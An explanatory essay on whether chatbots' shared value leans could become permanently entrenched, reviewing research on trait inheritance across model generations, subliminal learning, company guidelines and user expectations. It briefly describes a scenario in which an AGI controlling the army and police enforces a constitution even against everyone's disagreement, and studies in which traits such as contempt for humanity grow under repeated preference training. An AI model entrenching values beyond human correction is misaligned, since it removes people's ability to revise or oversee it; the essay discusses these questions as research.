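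In his Overcoming Bias review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's book mixes up two processes. In one, a power with unchanging values takes over the world. In the other, cultures compete until the values of the most successful have spread almost everywhere. Hanson also doubts that immortal AI would have stable values, because firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change.

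"AGI and Lock-In" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is mainly about how AGI could be used to enforce a set of values. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MacAskill summarizes the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power could write its values into a constitution, train an AGI to uphold it, and put that AGI in charge of the army and police, so that the constitution would be enforced even if nobody agreed with it. It could also store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted.

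Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of society as locked in once its long-run form, previously unpredictable, becomes predictable. By this definition, a society could lock in even variety, for example through a constitution strong enough to protect minorities forever.

No such power protects the preferences of today's chatbots. A company could store a model's weights for a century, but that would not stop users from leaving or the company from replacing the model. Still, chatbots' gradual influence could affect which values someone later enforces. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill said that decisions made now about AI's character may set precedents for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

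Even proponents are unsure about permanent lock-in. MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* argues that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its argument.

### The argument for gradual entrenchment

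Without an enforcer, chatbots' preferences could become permanent only if all of the following were true:

1. Leading models share a lean in values, which changes little between versions.
2. Using them moves people's values in that direction.
3. New models acquire the same lean from older models, from company guidelines or from users' expectations.
4. The forces that usually overturn dominant values are too weak to overturn these.

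There is good evidence that models lean toward similar values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned 106 models 150,000 times each and compared their answers, on a ten-value scale, with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of the least varied country.

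That comparison probably exaggerates how narrow the models are, because one person who answered thousands of questions would also give less varied answers than a whole nation would. Part of the difference between the models and people may come from the questions, since the models responded to scenarios the researchers had designed.

The lean also seems fairly stable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list the same three values first for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later GPT-4.1: stimulation, self-direction and hedonism. Wightman and colleagues likewise found that models' agreement with Europeans hardly changed between successive versions. But stability does not prove that new models inherit the lean from old ones, because developers may train each version on much of the same human text. A simple equation separates the two causes:

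Lₙ₊₁ = b + ρLₙ.

Here Lₙ is the lean of version n, b is the amount each version picks up from human text, and ρ is the fraction of its predecessor's lean that it inherits. If b is 10 points and ρ is 0.5, the lean settles at 20 points. If developers then balanced the human text so that b fell to zero, the next three versions would have leans of 10, 5 and 2.5 points. With b at zero, the lean would stay at 20 only if ρ were 1. A lean of 20 points in every version could also come from human text alone, with b at 20 and ρ at zero.

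There is much less evidence that using chatbots changes people's values. No study has shown a lasting change across a population, and the effects of single conversations on opinion mostly fade within months.

### New models that learn from old ones

One odd habit did pass between versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the chatbot's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

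OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them while training the Nerdy personality. The habit spread to answers given without that personality, and many examples with goblins and gremlins ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

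The company could fix the problem because employees and users had noticed it. They would be less likely to notice a chatbot that recommended independence from one's parents slightly too often.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traits grow stronger when models learn from their predecessors. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on answers or documents from the one before. They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour one set of answers over another, using the latest model's answers as the favoured set.

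| Training | Starting point for each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Original model | Trait persists or fades |
| Imitating documents | Original model | Trait persists or fades (it grew in 12 of 270 trials) |
| Preference training | Original model | Trait persists or fades |
| Preference training | Previous cycle's model | Trait often grows, sometimes to an extreme |

Imitation did not reliably make traits grow. The superstitious trait grew in one run with 24 starting examples, but with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated a successful run ten times with new random seeds, the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. Models with growing traits also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis. Preference training was more worrying because models could become more extreme and still seem to work.

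A trait can become entrenched without growing stronger, though. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive tone lasted at least 20 cycles at roughly constant strength, so ρ was close to 1. But these models learned the trait from data with nothing to counter it. Commercial developers also use human text and deliberate corrections, and Roe and colleagues do not know whether their results hold at commercial scale. For preference training, they propose starting again from the original model so that changes cannot build up.

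In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) used eight small models to test whether a company that supplies most of the text for future models passes on its own style. In each of five generations, all eight models wrote texts for a shared pool, and the researchers retrained each model on that pool from its original weights. When every model contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words.

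The researchers then had one model, Phi-2, write up to 90% of the pool. The other models came no closer to Phi-2's style than they had with equal shares. A 90% share mainly slowed the drift, by about two and a half generations. Replacing a quarter or half of the pool with human writing also slowed it. In this experiment, learning from older models therefore changed a style instead of preserving it, but the researchers did not measure values.

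Technical details can also affect how fast such changes happen in the laboratory. *Break Step* (2026) traces fast losses of variety in repeated training to programs that reuse the same random draws in every generation. All seven models that had lost variety this way kept it when the programs used fresh draws.

Filtering may not catch every trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second copy, trained on these paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

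This effect, called subliminal learning, may be narrow. Only two of the five animals produced a strong effect, and the teacher and student were copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the dolphin result.

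### Guidelines that outlast a model

Companies also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a "model spec". In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) suggest several reasons why early choices could persist, including that employees may resist changing what they have done before and that each generation of AI will help to develop the next. They offer these as plausible mechanisms and do not measure them.

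The goblins are a small piece of evidence that written instructions can have effects after a company stops using them. The Nerdy personality began as a short set of instructions, including one for "playful use of language". OpenAI created a reward based on them, and that reward affected a model that never received the instructions.

Competition could stop current preferences from becoming permanent in this way. If customers want an assistant that never lectures them, a company whose assistant does will lose them. MacAskill and Davidson regard this as the main objection to their view, but think competition leaves companies a lot of freedom. There will probably be only a few leading developers, and they may copy each other. Users are unlikely to switch chatbots over something that only mildly annoys them. And competition has little effect on how an AI behaves in rare events, such as a constitutional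 crisis.

Governments could also demand changes, and companies can rewrite their own documents. Publishing those documents makes change easier, because critics can point to a sentence they object to and tell intended behaviour from a fault, whereas an unwritten preference is harder to challenge.

### Users who expect what they already know

People may come to judge new chatbots by the ones they are used to. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of whether an AI should be "obedient" or "ethical". People used to AI with moral commitments may be horrified by one that helps with any legal request, while people used to AI as a tool may resent one that objects. Companies would then build what the public expected, so either expectation could sustain itself.

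No study has directly tested whether current model preferences could become permanent, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that raters prefer familiar text, which is some indirect evidence that they could. If chatbots make their way of giving advice familiar, raters may start to reward it in new models.

Familiarity can also work against a chatbot. Many people now avoid "delve" because they recognize it as a chatbot's word, and complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits. Public attitudes can change a great deal, as they did towards nuclear power and the pesticide DDT. MacAskill and Davidson use these cases to argue that opinion on AI is still open to influence, but the cases also show that a widely shared expectation can collapse.

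### Reasons to expect reversal, and whether they apply to values

The words chatbots favour change quickly, but their values have so far been steadier. Developers can probably change those too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that prompts were enough to shift some of a model's values, while more resistant ones required retraining. These changes did not reduce the models' general abilities. A value that looks fixed to users may therefore be easy for a company to change if it wants to.

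Competition between AI companies has not yet produced much variety in their models' values. Chinese and American models lean in the same direction, even though their makers answer to very different governments. Competition might add more variety if it led to chatbots that adapt their conclusions, and not just their arguments, to each user.

A word can lose its appeal once people notice it and associate it with AI, but a slant in values is harder to notice. Few participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment noticed that their writing assistant was slanted. However, political opponents have a motive to expose a slant in values that they don't have for a change in pronunciation. A slant on abortion will probably attract critics, but one on how often to visit one's grandparents may not.

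The history of standard languages is also somewhat reassuring. Black Philadelphians kept a distinct dialect despite hearing standard American English every day. This is less reassuring about values, because people can speak a standard language at work and a dialect at home more easily than they can believe euthanasia is acceptable at work and wrong at home.

Religions and local communities have their own schools, rituals and authorities to keep their values distinct. Countries' values moved apart between 1981 and 2022 even as global media expanded, so a shared source of information does not necessarily produce shared values.

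New generations have been another source of change. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that the same may be true of morals. He fears that this kind of change could end if people can one day design the values of their successors. A chatbot that taught every child the values of an earlier decade would pose a much weaker version of the same problem. Children would still influence each other, and in Milton Keynes that influence was enough for them to stop talking like their parents.

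### Whether convergence would be bad

John Stuart Mill argued that diversity helps people correct their mistakes. In a passage that Sourati and colleagues quote, he writes that nobody can come close to knowing the whole of a subject without hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". On this view, a society that agrees on a false belief needs dissenters to discover its mistake.

Whether this argument works depends partly on the size of the group. If nine people answer a factual question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 73% of the time. They do better if they all repeat the answer of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. But with 101 people, an independent majority is right about 98% of the time, while a group that repeats the chatbot is still right only 80% of the time because no one is left to outvote its errors.

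Even if moral questions have no correct answers, some convergence on them looks like progress. Most people would not want more variety of opinion about slavery, for example. People who see the tolerance that chatbots express as a similar advance have a reason to welcome its spread, but there is also reason to resist it for anyone who thinks it neglects duty or faith. Researchers cannot settle that disagreement by measuring how diverse people's values are.

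But the history of slavery also supports Mill. MacAskill argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists, who began as a small minority. If everyone else had taken moral advice from one source that reflected the common opinion of the time, the abolitionists might have found it harder to persuade them.

One reply to both sides is that how people come to agree matters more than whether they agree. MacAskill names "reason, reflection, and empathy" as the most important ways of improving moral views. By this standard, it is better for people to converge because they have examined the reasons for a view than because they have met it thousands of times. The experiments on biased writing assistants are troubling because people's opinions moved even when they had accepted none of the suggestions.

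The distinction is hard to apply. Most people who reject slavery grew up in societies that reject it and did not reach that view by reasoning. They could still defend it if challenged, so a belief should be judged by whether it would survive examination rather than by how it began. An argument can also persuade people without giving them a good reason. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the number of claims an AI made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a major cause of changes in values.

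People's approval of the outcome doesn't prove that it is good either. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "desired dystopia", which *What is lock in* explains as a world that people want even though it falls far short of what they could have had. If a chatbot had shaped people's standards as well as their opinions, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that the change was good.

MacAskill proposes giving AI broad prosocial aims and having it encourage users to think about their values, without promoting a particular morality. A Prospect review of his book similarly recommends a society that highly values moral exploration and lets different opinions compete. Wiblin raised the objection that many people find the idea of an AI with plans for their moral improvement creepy. Hanson worries that a central government strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition between values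 could itself lock values in.

Encouraging reflection could also make people more alike if every chatbot did it the same way. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI to influence how users reflect as well as what they conclude. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people's responses became more alike after they had seen general strategies for thinking.
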